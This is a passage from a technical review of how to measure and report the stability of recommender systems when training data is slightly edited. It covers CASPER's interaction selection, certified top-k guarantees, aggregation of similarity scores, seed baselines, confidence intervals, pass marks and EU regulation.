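Oh and colleagues developed CASPER, a method that picks one interaction to edit by estimating how many later interactions depend on it. CASPER needs the training data and the maximum history length the model uses, but not the model's parameters.

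The idea came from a preliminary test on LatentCross, the model that was usually the most stable under random edits. Replacing the item in a random user's first interaction gave an RBO of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for a random interaction and 0.99 for a user's last one. Deletions and insertions followed the same pattern. Oh and colleagues call this a cascading effect, because an early change can affect more of the later updates.

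CASPER represents the possible paths of this effect as a graph. It links each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction with the same item. An interaction's descendants are all the later interactions reachable through these links. CASPER edits the interaction with the most descendants.

Suppose a shop has recorded seven purchases, in this order:

| Purchase | Same customer's next | Same product's next | Descendants |
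|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dev, lamp | 6 | none | 1 |
| 2. Ana, kettle | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Ben, kettle | 5 | none | 2 |
| 4. Ana, tray | none | 6 | 1 |
| 5. Ben, teapot | none | 7 | 1 |
| 6. Dev, tray | none | none | 0 |
| 7. Cleo, teapot | none | none | 0 |

Ana's kettle leads to her tray and to Ben's kettle. The tray leads to Dev's tray, and Ben's kettle leads to Ben's teapot and then to Cleo's. This makes five descendants, so CASPER edits purchase 2. Dev's lamp came first but has only one descendant. (Oh and colleagues also count the interaction itself, which adds one to every score and doesn't affect the choice.)

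An interaction always has more descendants than any interaction it leads to, so CASPER only needs to score interactions with no incoming links, which are purchases 1 and 2 in the example. The tester then retrains once on the edited data. In tests with 10,000 to 1,000,000 interactions, the running time grew almost in proportion to dataset size.

Oh and colleagues compared CASPER with several other ways of choosing an interaction to delete. TracIn picks the training record that did the most to reduce the model's error. Rev.Adv. designs a fake user to damage accuracy, and they adapted it by deleting the first interaction of the real user most similar to the fake one. These are the RBO scores on Foursquare, averaged over three repeats:

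| Deleted interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| A random user's first | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| A random user's last | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| TracIn's choice | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Rev.Adv.'s choice | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| CASPER's choice | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

LatentCross was the most stable of the four models under random deletion but the least stable under CASPER, so a developer who chose a model by its average score under random deletion would have picked the one most vulnerable to CASPER.

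LSTM, by contrast, scored between 0.77 and 0.79 whichever interaction was deleted. We would expect this if almost any disturbance changes the course of its training, so that the choice of interaction hardly matters. Its seed baseline might well be about the same.

Deleting the records that TracIn selected changed the recommendations of JODIE and LatentCross less than deleting random records did. Removing the record that helps a model's accuracy most therefore may not change the most recommendations.

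Replacing an item caused even larger changes. When CASPER replaced the item in the chosen interaction with the least popular one, RBO fell to 0.52 for both JODIE and LatentCross, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for random replacements. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unpopular item produces an unusually large update to the model. On LatentCross, the disturbance grew roughly in proportion to the number of deletions, from one to eight.

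It is less clear how much the graph contributes. CASPER tends to choose interactions near the start of the whole dataset, while the first interaction of a random user who joined late may come much later. A fairer control would delete random records from the first training batch. If those deletions changed recommendations as much as CASPER's, counting descendants would be unnecessary.

### Early or late interactions?

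Oh and colleagues found that early edits change the lists most. Betello and colleagues instead found that removing each user's ten latest interactions changed SASRec's lists on MovieLens 1M far more than removing the ten earliest. They attribute the difference to the different experimental setting.

The main difference is the amount of data changed. Oh and colleagues edited one record, which hardly affected accuracy, so their test mostly measures how a tiny disturbance grows during training. Betello and colleagues removed about 60,000 records of users' most recent choices from MovieLens 1M. Recent choices usually predict a user's next choice better than older ones do, so the model had much less evidence of current tastes and its accuracy fell sharply. Their test therefore mostly measures the value of the lost information.

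The models also differ. In the table above, deleting a late interaction disturbed LatentCross and JODIE less than deleting an early one, but it disturbed TiSASRec more (0.85 for late and 0.88 for early). TiSASRec uses the same basic mechanism as SASRec, so the two studies may agree on this point. TiSASRec and LSTM also use at most 50 interactions per user, which limits how far the effect of an early edit can spread. The differences for JODIE and TiSASRec are small, though, and come from only three repeats.

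CASPER also assumes that the model trains on records in chronological order, so that earlier records affect more of the updates. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well without this order. If the program shuffles the records before each pass, earlier interactions no longer tend to affect more updates than later ones.

Even with ordered training, the explanation seems incomplete. The models trained for up to 50 passes, so a late record could still affect the model in up to 49 passes after the first. Early deletions also shift more of the later records from one batch to another, but this can't explain why early replacements were so damaging, because replacing a record doesn't shift the others. Information that the model carries along a user's history within each pass may also contribute.

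It is better to test edits at both the start and the end of a user's history, since either could be more sensitive, and to test single edits separately from large removals.

### What a search can establish

A search gives an upper bound on worst-case stability. If it finds an edit that lowers similarity to 0.67, the true worst case is 0.67 or lower. If it finds nothing below 0.95, it may have missed a much worse edit. For JODIE, the most damaging deletion found by CASPER gave a similarity of 0.79, but Rev.Adv. found one that gave 0.72. A report should therefore give the lowest similarity found by any method and list the methods and number of edits tried.

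The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose edits typically give a similarity of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03 that comes entirely from training randomness. The lowest of 100 scores would then be around 0.77, even though no edit was worse than any other. To check whether an edit really is worse, the tester should repeat it with new seeds and compare it with random edits under the same seeds. CASPER largely avoids this problem because it chooses the interaction before seeing any retrained results.

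When the model is fixed, a tester can often try every possible change. A history of 100 interactions allows only 100 single deletions, and testing each one requires generating a new recommendation list but not retraining the model. The tester can therefore find the deletion that changes the most recommendations for each user. Replacing any one interaction with any of 10,000 items gives a million possibilities per user, so a complete search may be practical only for a sample of users.

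For retraining tests, dedicated successors to these two search methods are hard to find. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) still cites Oh and colleagues' 2022 work for measuring how lists respond to small perturbations. The most relevant recent techniques come from unlearning, which removes a user's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

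Many of these techniques use influence functions, which estimate how deleting a record would change the model. If the model minimizes the average error over $n$ records, deleting record $z$ changes its parameters by approximately

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the slope of the error on that record and $H$ is the curvature of the average error. For a model that just predicts the average of ten ratings, suppose the average is 4 and the tester deletes a rating of 1. With half the squared difference as the error, the slope is 3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.3. The true increase is 0.33.

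A tester could estimate the effect of every deletion this way and retrain only for the most promising ones. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) reduces the computation by limiting it to the area around the deleted interaction in a graph of users and items. According to *Obliviate* (2026), a fuller method called IFRU nearly matches real retraining but needs a lot of computation and memory. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that influence functions remain difficult to apply to deep models. Influence functions would probably also miss the effects that CASPER exploits, because they estimate how the best-fitting model changes and ignore the training steps that lead to it.

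### Guarantees for top-k lists

A guarantee is a lower bound that holds for every allowed change, including ones that nobody has tried. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, prove one for added fake users. If $L_u$ is a user's list before the change and $L'_u$ is the list after it, their method guarantees that

$$|L_u \cap L'_u| \ge r$$

whatever ratings up to $e$ fake users submit. The number $r$ can differ from user to user.

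They obtain this by replacing a single recommender with a vote. For MovieLens 100K, by default they train 100,000 small recommenders, each on a random sample of 200 users. Each recommends one item to every user in its sample, and a user's final list is the ten items with the most votes. A single fake user appears in only about 21% of the samples, so most of the votes stay the same.

The voting rule limits how strong the guarantee can be. Consider the recommenders that vote for Ana, and let $q$ be the share of them with no fake users in their samples. For the strongest guarantee, the unaffected votes would be split evenly among $r$ items, giving each a share of $q/r$. In the worst case, all the other votes go to new items. To leave fewer than $r$ of the original ten in the list, an attacker must get $11-r$ new items above the $r$ favourites, and can give each of them $(1-q)/(11-r)$ of the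 votes. The favourites are safe only if

$$\frac{q}{r} > \frac{1-q}{11-r}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad r < 11q$$

For the 943 users of MovieLens 100K, this gives the following maximum values of $r$:

| Fake users | Samples of 200 users | Samples of 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 items | 10 of 10 items |
| 5 | 3 of 10 items | 8 of 10 items |
| 10 | 1 of 10 items | 6 of 10 items |

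Actual guarantees will often be weaker, because real votes are rarely split so favourably and the tester must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of recommenders. With the default samples, eleven fake users, just over 1% of all users, are enough to eliminate the guarantee. Smaller samples give stronger guarantees, but Jia and colleagues warn that they can make the recommendations less accurate.

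With samples of 300 users, accuracy was about the same as for an ordinary recommender. With or without voting, an average of 33% of the recommendations were films the user had rated in the held-back data.

The guarantee covers much larger changes than a stray click, because each fake user may rate all 1,682 films, or 1.7% of all the ratings. However, it covers only added users, not deleted or replaced interactions. It also applies only to the voting system, so it doesn't show how stable a recommender already in use is. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting how many items a fake user can rate would allow stronger guarantees.

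*RobustMask* (2025) provides a related guarantee for text edits in search engines. It certifies that substituting a limited number of words in a document ranked below the top K cannot move that document into the top K. A similar guarantee would be useful for recommenders that read product descriptions, although it would only cover edits to items outside the recommended list.

*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* deals with deletions, but its guarantee usually covers only most of them. The method returns at least $k$ items and adds more when there are near-ties at the end of the list. It guarantees that for at least a share $1-\delta$ of single deletions, the sets returned before and after have at least $k$ items in common. This requires the scores to be stable already, meaning that the combined change in all the scores is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ for all but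 a share $\delta$ of deletions.

The researchers tested it on Netflix ratings. They drew 1,000 users, ranked 17,770 films by a slightly adjusted average rating, and removed one user at a time, repeating this with 100 different samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the 21st film joins the list if its score is within about 0.007 stars of the 20th film's, assuming no other films are close.

| | Ordinary top 20 | With near-ties added |
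|---|---|---|
| Removals that left fewer than 20 films in common, on average | 12% | 0.9% |
| The same figure for the worst sample | 85% | 3.8% |
| Average length of the list | 20 | 21.2 |

The 85% sounds worse than it is, because the average Jaccard similarity for the ordinary top 20 was 0.988, so a removal that changed the list typically swapped only about one film. The experiment produced one ranking for everyone, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for personalized lists.

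A guarantee that covers most removals may not cover the worst one. With 1,000 users and $\delta = 0.01$, ten of the 1,000 possible removals may break the condition, and those may be the ones an attacker would choose. To cover every removal, $\delta$ has to be below 1/1,000. Simple vote counts meet this requirement. If each of $n$ customers votes for one product and a product's score is its share of the votes, removing any customer changes the scores by at most $\sqrt{2}/n$ in total, so the guarantee holds for every customer with $\delta = 0$.

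## Turning the measurements into a score

Comparing the lists of 1,000 users after ten perturbations, with five retrainings per perturbation, produces 50,000 similarity values. Someone choosing between two recommenders usually wants one number. Each step in reducing the values to one number discards information, so two testers can report very different scores from the same lists.

Suppose a shop with 1,000 customers edits its data slightly, retrains its recommender and compares everyone's top-10 lists. It finds that 900 customers keep nine of their ten recommendations and 100 keep only one. The mean overlap is

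$$\frac{900 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.1}{1000} = 0.82$$

This sounds fairly stable, although a tenth of the customers now see almost entirely different products.

### Accuracy loss and output change

Apart from certified guarantees, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two families of score. Accuracy-loss scores, which they call "offset on metrics", compare an accuracy metric before the change ($M$) and after it ($M'$):

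$$\Delta M = \frac{|M' - M|}{M}$$

If NDCG falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the loss is 10%. Output-change scores ("offset on output") compare the lists themselves:

$$\Delta O = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \text{sim}(L_u, L'_u)$$

where $U$ is the set of users and $L_u$ and $L'_u$ are a user's lists before and after. The name is confusing because this is a similarity, so a high value means that little changed. The shop's 0.82 is a score of this kind.

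The survey lists 26 publications that use accuracy-loss scores and three that use output change. Accuracy-loss scores are easy to compute, but gains for some users can cancel losses for others. In the survey's example, two users each have one of their three recommendations replaced. One gains a hit and the other loses one, so the hit rate stays the same and $\Delta M$ is zero.

The absolute value in the formula can also mislead. In one of the survey's experiments, fake users attacked several versions of SASRec, each with a different defence. The version with a defence called LoRec had the largest offset, 3.1%, which looks like the worst result. In fact its NDCG had risen from 6.52 to 6.72. A signed version avoids this:

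$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{M - M'}{M}$$

Cheng and colleagues call the same formula the "drop rate" but use it for a different comparison. Their $M$ is the accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, and their $M'$ is the accuracy on test data with a different distribution. This comparison doesn't require editing interactions or retraining, so a published drop rate may describe a shift in the test data rather than a perturbation.

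A percentage drop also doesn't show how accurate each recommender is. If one recommender's accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and another's falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the first has the larger drop (10% versus 5%) but is still almost twice as accurate. It is better to report accuracy before and after the input change along with the percentage.

Defences have a score of their own, "robustness improvement", which is supposed to give the share of the lost accuracy that a defence restores. If the hit rate is 0.40 normally, 0.30 under attack and 0.38 under attack with the defence, the formula that Cheng and colleagues print gives

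$$1 - \frac{0.38 - 0.40}{0.30 - 0.40} = 0.80$$

Zhang and colleagues print a version with a different denominator, which gives 0.75. Their version divides by zero if the defence has no effect, so the first version seems to be correct.

The two families of measures can rank recommenders in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues added 10% random misclicks to a dataset of news reading and retrained two models, SASRec and a matrix factorization model (the type that includes SVD). SASRec lost 16% of its NDCG and matrix factorization lost 22%, so SASRec looks more robust by accuracy. Matrix factorization looks more robust by the survey's measure of output change, which is the share of users whose new first recommendation was already in their old list of 50. This share was 65% for matrix factorization and 25% for SASRec. (The measure resembles TopOut but checks the new first item instead of the old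 one, and higher is better.) Without a seed baseline, we can't tell how much of the change in SASRec's recommendations came from the misclicks.

The choice of measure does not always matter this much. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), a paper on language models, argues for comparing outputs because an accuracy score mixes performance with robustness, but all the robustness measures it tested showed similar trends. For recommenders, reporting one score from each family takes little extra work, since both use the same lists.

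### The similarity measure and the length of the list

Using Jaccard similarity instead of overlap lowers the shop's score to 0.74. The 900 customers who keep nine items score 9/11, or 0.82, and the other 100 score 1/19, or 0.05. Converting the mean overlap of 0.82 directly into a Jaccard similarity gives the wrong score, 0.69, because the conversion works only for an individual customer's lists, not for averages.

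The length of the list can matter more. Suppose the item that the 900 customers lost was always the tenth, and the first nine stayed in the same order. With k = 5, these customers would all score 1, and the mean would be at least 0.90. If the page shows ten products, that mean would not reflect the loss of the tenth.

### Averages and the worst-off users

The shop would also get a mean of 0.82 if 800 customers kept eight items and 200 kept nine, but then nobody would have lost more than two recommendations. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) argues that evaluators should look at how a metric varies across users and who gets the low values, because an average cannot show how a system affects different people.

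The average of the lowest tenth of scores is safer than a low percentile, which can give odd results when users fall into separate groups. In the shop, the 100th-lowest score is 0.10 and the 101st is 0.90. The most common way of interpolating between them puts the 10th percentile at 0.82, the same as the mean, whereas the average of the lowest tenth is 0.10.

If individual scores are noisy, the lowest tenth will always look bad, even when all users are equally stable. Suppose every user has a long-run overlap of 0.85, and chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest tenth in a single run will average about 0.67. To find out whether the same users keep losing their recommendations, a tester can pick the lowest tenth in one set of runs and measure their stability in another.

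The score also depends on which users are included in the average. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* reports how much NDCG@10 changes when the candidates arrive in a different order. For one method, the average change fell from 0.138 with 20 candidates to 0.027 with 200. This makes the method look five times as stable on the longer lists, largely because most users with 200 candidates scored zero in every order, which counts as no change. Among users who scored above zero at least once, the average change was 0.176 with 20 candidates and 0.157 with 200. For the other method, the average change among such users rose from 0.221 to 0.260.

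### Differences between groups of users

Splitting users into groups before the test is more informative than looking for the lowest scores afterwards. Oh and colleagues split users by MRR into the top fifth, the bottom fifth and everyone in between, and compared how stable each group's top-10 lists were. They found that users with the poorest recommendations also get the least stable ones. This pattern appeared on both Foursquare and LastFM when CASPER chose the deletion and LatentCross was the model.

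Near-ties are a likely cause. If a model gives many items similar scores for a user, a slight shift in those scores will reorder them. Oh and colleagues cite related work on classifiers, in which removing one training record mainly affected the cases where the model was least confident.

They regard the difference as a possible source of unfairness and recommend checking stability by group before deployment. Knowing each group's seed baseline would also help. If users with poor recommendations also get very different lists after retraining on identical data, the model is unstable for them in general, and the deleted record may explain little of the change in their lists.

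Besides grouping users by accuracy, a tester could split them by gender, an option in the toolkit by Ovaisi and colleagues, or look at new users separately, since one edit changes a larger share of their short histories.

### Averages and worst cases over perturbations

With several perturbations, the order of the calculations matters. Suppose the shop tries ten edits, and after each one 900 customers keep nine items and 100 keep one. The 100 who keep one may be the same customers every time or a different group after each edit.

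| Score | Same 100 customers | Different 100 each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all customers and edits | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lowest average for any single edit | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lowest tenth, after averaging each customer's ten scores | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Average of each customer's lowest score | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the cases. The third row identifies customers whose recommendations are persistently unstable, and the fourth shows how badly an unlucky edit can affect a typical customer's recommendations. "Worst-case stability" could mean the second or fourth row, so a report should specify which one it uses.

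### One perturbation size or several

A score for a single size of perturbation can favour the wrong recommender. Here are invented scores for two of them:

| Interactions deleted | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

One recommender may handle stray clicks better while another handles larger losses of data better, so some researchers publish a curve showing how accuracy changes as the data gets worse. Wang and colleagues raise the share of missing or noisy training data from 10% to 50% and plot Recall@20 on three datasets. As more data goes missing, recommenders based on diffusion, a technique that learns to reconstruct data from noise, lose accuracy more slowly than the others. Betello and colleagues also report results as they remove more interactions from each user.

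Averaging the curve's height turns it back into one number, but the result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100, A averages 0.76 and B averages 0.75. On an ordinary axis, the larger deletions take up most of the width, and A averages 0.67 and B averages 0.73. It is simpler to report the scores at two or three deletion sizes that correspond to realistic events.

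The shape of the curve can also suggest why the output changes. If similarity falls to 0.80 after one deletion and is still 0.80 after 100, the amount of missing data probably isn't causing the drop. We would expect this pattern when any disturbance makes training follow a different path.

### Raw scores and the seed baseline

Suppose the shop also retrains on unchanged data with new seeds, and the average overlap is 0.85. Customers then lose an average of 1.5 of their ten recommendations without any edit. With the edit they lose 1.8, so the edit accounts for 0.3 of a recommendation and ordinary turnover from retraining accounts for the other 1.5.

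This subtraction is fair only if the models trained on edited data also use new seeds. If they keep the original seed, the score after the edit can be higher than the baseline.

Averages can still hide what happened to the 100 customers who kept one item. Both of these situations have an overall baseline of 0.85:

| Baseline for the 900 | Baseline for the 100 | Effect of the edit on the 900 | Effect of the edit on the 100 |
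|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | none | −0.30 |
| 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.03 | none |

In the first case, the edit harms only the customers whose lists were already unstable. In the second, those customers' lists would have changed just as much without the edit, and the small effect is on everyone else's lists. To distinguish the two cases, the tester needs a baseline for each group that shows how much its lists change without the edit.

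Reporting the raw score and the baseline side by side is better than dividing the score by the baseline (0.82/0.85 = 0.96 here), because the ratio favors recommenders that are unstable to begin with. When Betello and colleagues removed the ten earliest interactions, GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York had an FRBO of 0.105, compared with a seed baseline of 0.110, a ratio of 0.95. For SASRec on MovieLens 1M, the figures were 0.399 and 0.549, a ratio of 0.73. GRU4Rec looks much more robust by this measure, although its lists have almost nothing in common from one training run to the next.

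Studies of AI shopping advice use the same kind of reference point. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 between the brands that two providers' models recommended. Asking one model the same question twice on the same day gave a similarity of 0.50 to 0.61, so variation within a single model could account for a good part of the difference between providers.

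Qiu and colleagues also kept one model and changed only how it broke ties at the end of the top-10 list. The two resulting lists shared about 9.94 items on average, so ties explain almost none of the roughly eight items that changed between seeds.

### Confidence intervals

A test with 1,000 users seems to have plenty of data, but in a retraining test all the users share the same retrained model. If that training run happens to turn out unusually different, everyone's similarity falls together. More users won't average this out. If $U$ users each receive a list from $R$ independent retrainings, the variance of the mean score is roughly

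$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{U} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{UR}$$

where $\sigma_u$ measures lasting differences between users, $\sigma_r$ measures differences between retrainings that affect everyone, and $\sigma_e$ covers the remaining variation. With many users, the first and last terms almost vanish, and only more retrainings can reduce the middle one. With one retraining, there is no way to estimate it at all.

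Suppose the shop's 0.82 is the average of five retrainings, each with a new random edit and compared with a different original model. The mean overlaps are 0.79, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.0255. The 95% interval is

$$0.82 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.0255}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.82 \pm 0.03$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier from the t-distribution for five values. Treating the 5,000 user comparisons as independent would give ±0.007 instead. That interval excludes the seed baseline of 0.85 and suggests that the edit had a clear effect. The correct one just includes 0.85, so the effect could be zero. (The baseline is an estimate as well, which adds more uncertainty.)

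*Beyond Semantic IDs* computes its interval this way when it compares two recommenders. Each training run covers all 6,040 test users, but the interval is calculated from seven differences, one for each pair of runs. The interval for the average difference in Recall@10 is 0.0021 to 0.0193, and all seven differences favour the same recommender. If there were no real difference and each pair were equally likely to favour either recommender, all seven would favour the same one with a probability of 2 in 128, or 1.6%. With five pairs, the probability would be 6.3%, so this check needs at least six pairs to meet the usual 5% standard.

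Comparing each of five original models with each of five edited models gives 25 similarity values. These aren't independent either, because each model appears in five of them. The earlier method of regrouping the ten models accounts for this dependence because it moves whole models between groups.

*Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026), a study of educational recommenders, combines the two kinds of uncertainty more informally. It trains with different seeds, computes an interval over test cases for each run, and counts how many intervals exclude zero. This shows whether a conclusion holds after retraining, but it doesn't give an interval for the average.

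When a test uses one trained model and gives each user a separate edit, users are a reasonable unit for computing the interval, but the interval then applies only to that model. If one edit affects many users, as when the tester rewrites a popular product's description, the edits are the units. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) has a similar problem because its 37,000 runs reuse the same prompts. Its intervals are wider when it groups results by prompt than when it treats each result as independent.

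### Pass marks

Shriver and colleagues turn a score into a test that a recommender can pass or fail:

$$f\{d(L_u, L'_u) : u \in U\} < \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance between a user's two lists, $f$ combines the distances into one number, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable value of that number. If $d$ is one minus the overlap, $f$ is the average over all users, and $\delta = 0.20$, the shop passes with a score of 0.18. If $f$ is instead the average over the tenth of users whose lists change most, the score is 0.90 and the shop fails. The choice of $f$ can therefore matter more than the choice of $\delta$.

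They don't propose a universal value for $\delta$, because the right value depends on the application and the dataset. They suggest trying different thresholds on the initial system and using the result as a baseline for later versions. This makes sense for catching sudden deterioration, but a tester should keep the first version as a fixed reference. If the overlap may fall by 0.02 with each release, ten releases can lower it from 0.85 to 0.65 without any of them failing.

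The pass rule also has to allow for uncertainty. If the minimum overlap is 0.80, the shop's mean of 0.82 is high enough, but its interval extends down to 0.79. A cautious rule would require the whole interval to be above 0.80. With the same spread between runs, nine retrainings would narrow the interval to about ±0.02, which is roughly what the shop needs to pass.

Outside bodies offer little help in setting a pass mark. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO (2021), is an overview of existing methods, and the second, ISO (2023), explains how to select and apply mathematical proofs of robustness. A third part, on statistical methods, is the closest to the tests described here, and ISO lists it as a draft on which voting has closed. According to ISO's summary, it covers how to select, apply and manage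 the methods. The summary doesn't mention a pass mark.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Commission's edition of the text, *Article 15*, contains no numerical threshold and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare robustness scores. An ordinary film or shopping recommender would not normally count as high-risk, though one used in recruitment might. According to another edition, also titled *Article 15*, the rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

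The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to large recommenders because it requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the audit rules and calls for tests of algorithmic systems, which may include simulated environments and adversarial testing. The auditor bases the audit criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor compliance. A platform that used a stability threshold as one of these benchmarks could therefore expect an auditor to examine it, but the platform would have set the threshold itself. If the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" conclusion.

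The regulation defines a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect the audit's conclusions. The definition gives no number and doesn't cover how much recommendation lists may change. The advice on sampling is more useful for stability tests. For example, auditors should sample from the different groups that personalization creates, or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

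### A template for reporting a score

The right-hand column continues the shop example, with the missing details invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 12, 1,000 users, 10,000 items, 100,000 training interactions |
| Type of test | Retraining, with a new seed for every model |
| Perturbation | 100 random deletions (0.1%) |
| Comparison | Overlap@10, with ties in the order shown on the live page |
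| Runs | 5 original and 5 edited models, compared in 5 separate pairs |
| Mean over users | 0.82, 95% interval 0.79 to 0.85 across retrainings |
| Seed baseline | 0.85, averaged over the 10 possible pairs of original models |
| Worst-off tenth of users | 0.10, with a seed baseline of 0.40 for the same users |
| Groups chosen in advance | Fifth with the lowest accuracy: 0.52, seed baseline 0.66 |
| Lowest mean for any edit | 0.79, from 5 random edits and no targeted search |
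| Other sizes | 0.85 after 1 deletion, 0.84 after 10 |
| Accuracy | NDCG@10 of 0.120 before and 0.119 after |
| Pass mark | Lower end of the interval above 0.80, based on version 1; not met |

A fixed-model test uses the repeat check on unedited inputs instead of the seed baseline, and the report should include whether deleted items could return to the list. For a test on star ratings, the report should also include the size of the rating changes.

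If there is room for only one sentence, it could be "After we deleted 0.1% of interactions and retrained, users kept 8.2 of their 10 recommendations on average, compared with 8.5 after retraining on unchanged data, and the least stable tenth of users kept 1, compared with 4."

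## What a low score means and whether it can be raised

A low stability score means that small changes in the data easily change the recommendations. The recommendations may still be good, since the new lists may be as accurate as the old ones. Whether the instability is worth fixing depends on what people use the lists for and whether a remedy improves the lists or only the score.

### Why instability can matter at equal accuracy

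The argument for stability is clearest when the stakes are high. Oh and colleagues (2022) imagine a system that recommends treatments from health records. If the system is unstable, an error in digitizing one patient's handwritten notes could change the treatment it recommends for another patient, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

Researchers call the general problem predictive multiplicity, meaning that several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that multiplicity affected 44% of cases with linear models and 69% with decision trees in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They also repeat the argument that US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, which is harder if an equally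 accurate model would have approved the loan. This argument also applies to systems that recommend loans or housing, but it is much weaker for film recommendations.

Stability can also help a developer choose between models. In an invented example from a University of Siegen thesis proposal, two runs of one algorithm have NDCG@5 scores of 0.810 and 0.808 but recommend completely different films. Two runs of another algorithm score 0.800 and 0.798, and only one film in five changes. According to the proposal, the second algorithm may be the better choice, for example if developers have to explain the recommendations. This seems reasonable when accuracy differs by only 0.01, since a new seed can change it by more.

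The last argument is that inconsistent recommendations make users trust a recommender less. Adomavicius and Zhang infer this from consumer research in which people found online advisers less informative when the advisers' past opinions had fluctuated more. They didn't test it, and they called for studies of how users behave.

### Why a low score may be harmless

Many different lists may be equally good. In the drug-screening experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the lists from different seeds had little in common, but no seed was clearly better on average. The seeds differed more on individual queries. When each model picked five candidates per query from a smaller set with laboratory measurements, two seeds differed by an average of 0.32 active molecules or 0.55 active proteins. Similarly, two recommenders can be equally good overall even if one serves a particular user better.

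Differences between good lists can even be useful. If two equally accurate algorithms recommend different relevant items, the Siegen proposal suggests taking half the list from each.

Some recommendation lists should also change when the input changes slightly. *FINEST* gives the example of a new user with very few interactions, each of which is important evidence. A low score that comes mostly from such users is not a reason to make the recommender less responsive.

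A more basic objection is that a useless recommender can get a perfect score. Suppose a shop shows everyone the ten products with the most purchases. Deleting one purchase lowers one product's count by 1, so if the tenth product leads the eleventh by at least two purchases, the same ten products stay on the list and overlap@10 is 1 for every user. The seed baseline is also 1, because counting involves no randomness.

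A weaker version of the same trick is harder to spot. Suppose a personalized recommender keeps six of its ten items after a perturbation. The developer then gives five of the ten places to fixed bestsellers and fills the rest with personal recommendations that change as much as before. The overlap becomes

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

The score has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, although the personal recommendations are no more stable than before. To detect this, a tester can also measure the overlap between different users' lists, which is at least 0.5 here because everyone sees the same five bestsellers. If a change to the recommender raises both the score and this overlap, some of the extra stability probably comes from weaker personalization.

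Stability can also make an arbitrary choice permanent. Meyer and colleagues describe a concern that if every employer uses the same hiring model, an applicant whom an equally good model would have selected may be rejected everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) accepts that multiplicity (equally good models making different decisions) can be harmful in medicine and law, but argues that it is not inherently bad and that deliberate randomness can help prevent such uniform outcomes. Something similar could happen to sellers or musicians on a recommendation service, since a song that just misses the top ten will keep missing it if the lists never change.

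### Whether users notice or mind

A stability test compares two lists that a service could show a user at the same moment, but the user sees only one of them. Users can notice instability only when their list changes over time, for instance after the service retrains its model overnight.

Some change over time seems to be welcome. In *Temporal Diversity in Recommender Systems*, Lathia, Hailes and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate five "weekly" lists of ten films, and received 104 completed surveys. When the list was always the ten biggest box-office hits, its average rating fell from 2.9 stars to 2.3. When about seven of the ten films were replaced with other hits each week, the rating stayed around 3.1. The overlap between those lists from one week to the next was about 0.3, which would look poor in a stability test but did no visible harm here. When asked directly, 86% of respondents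 said it was important for recommendations to change over time.

The participants saw the five lists one after another, separated only by a screen of DVD covers, so the survey may exaggerate how quickly people get bored. The lists also weren't personalized.

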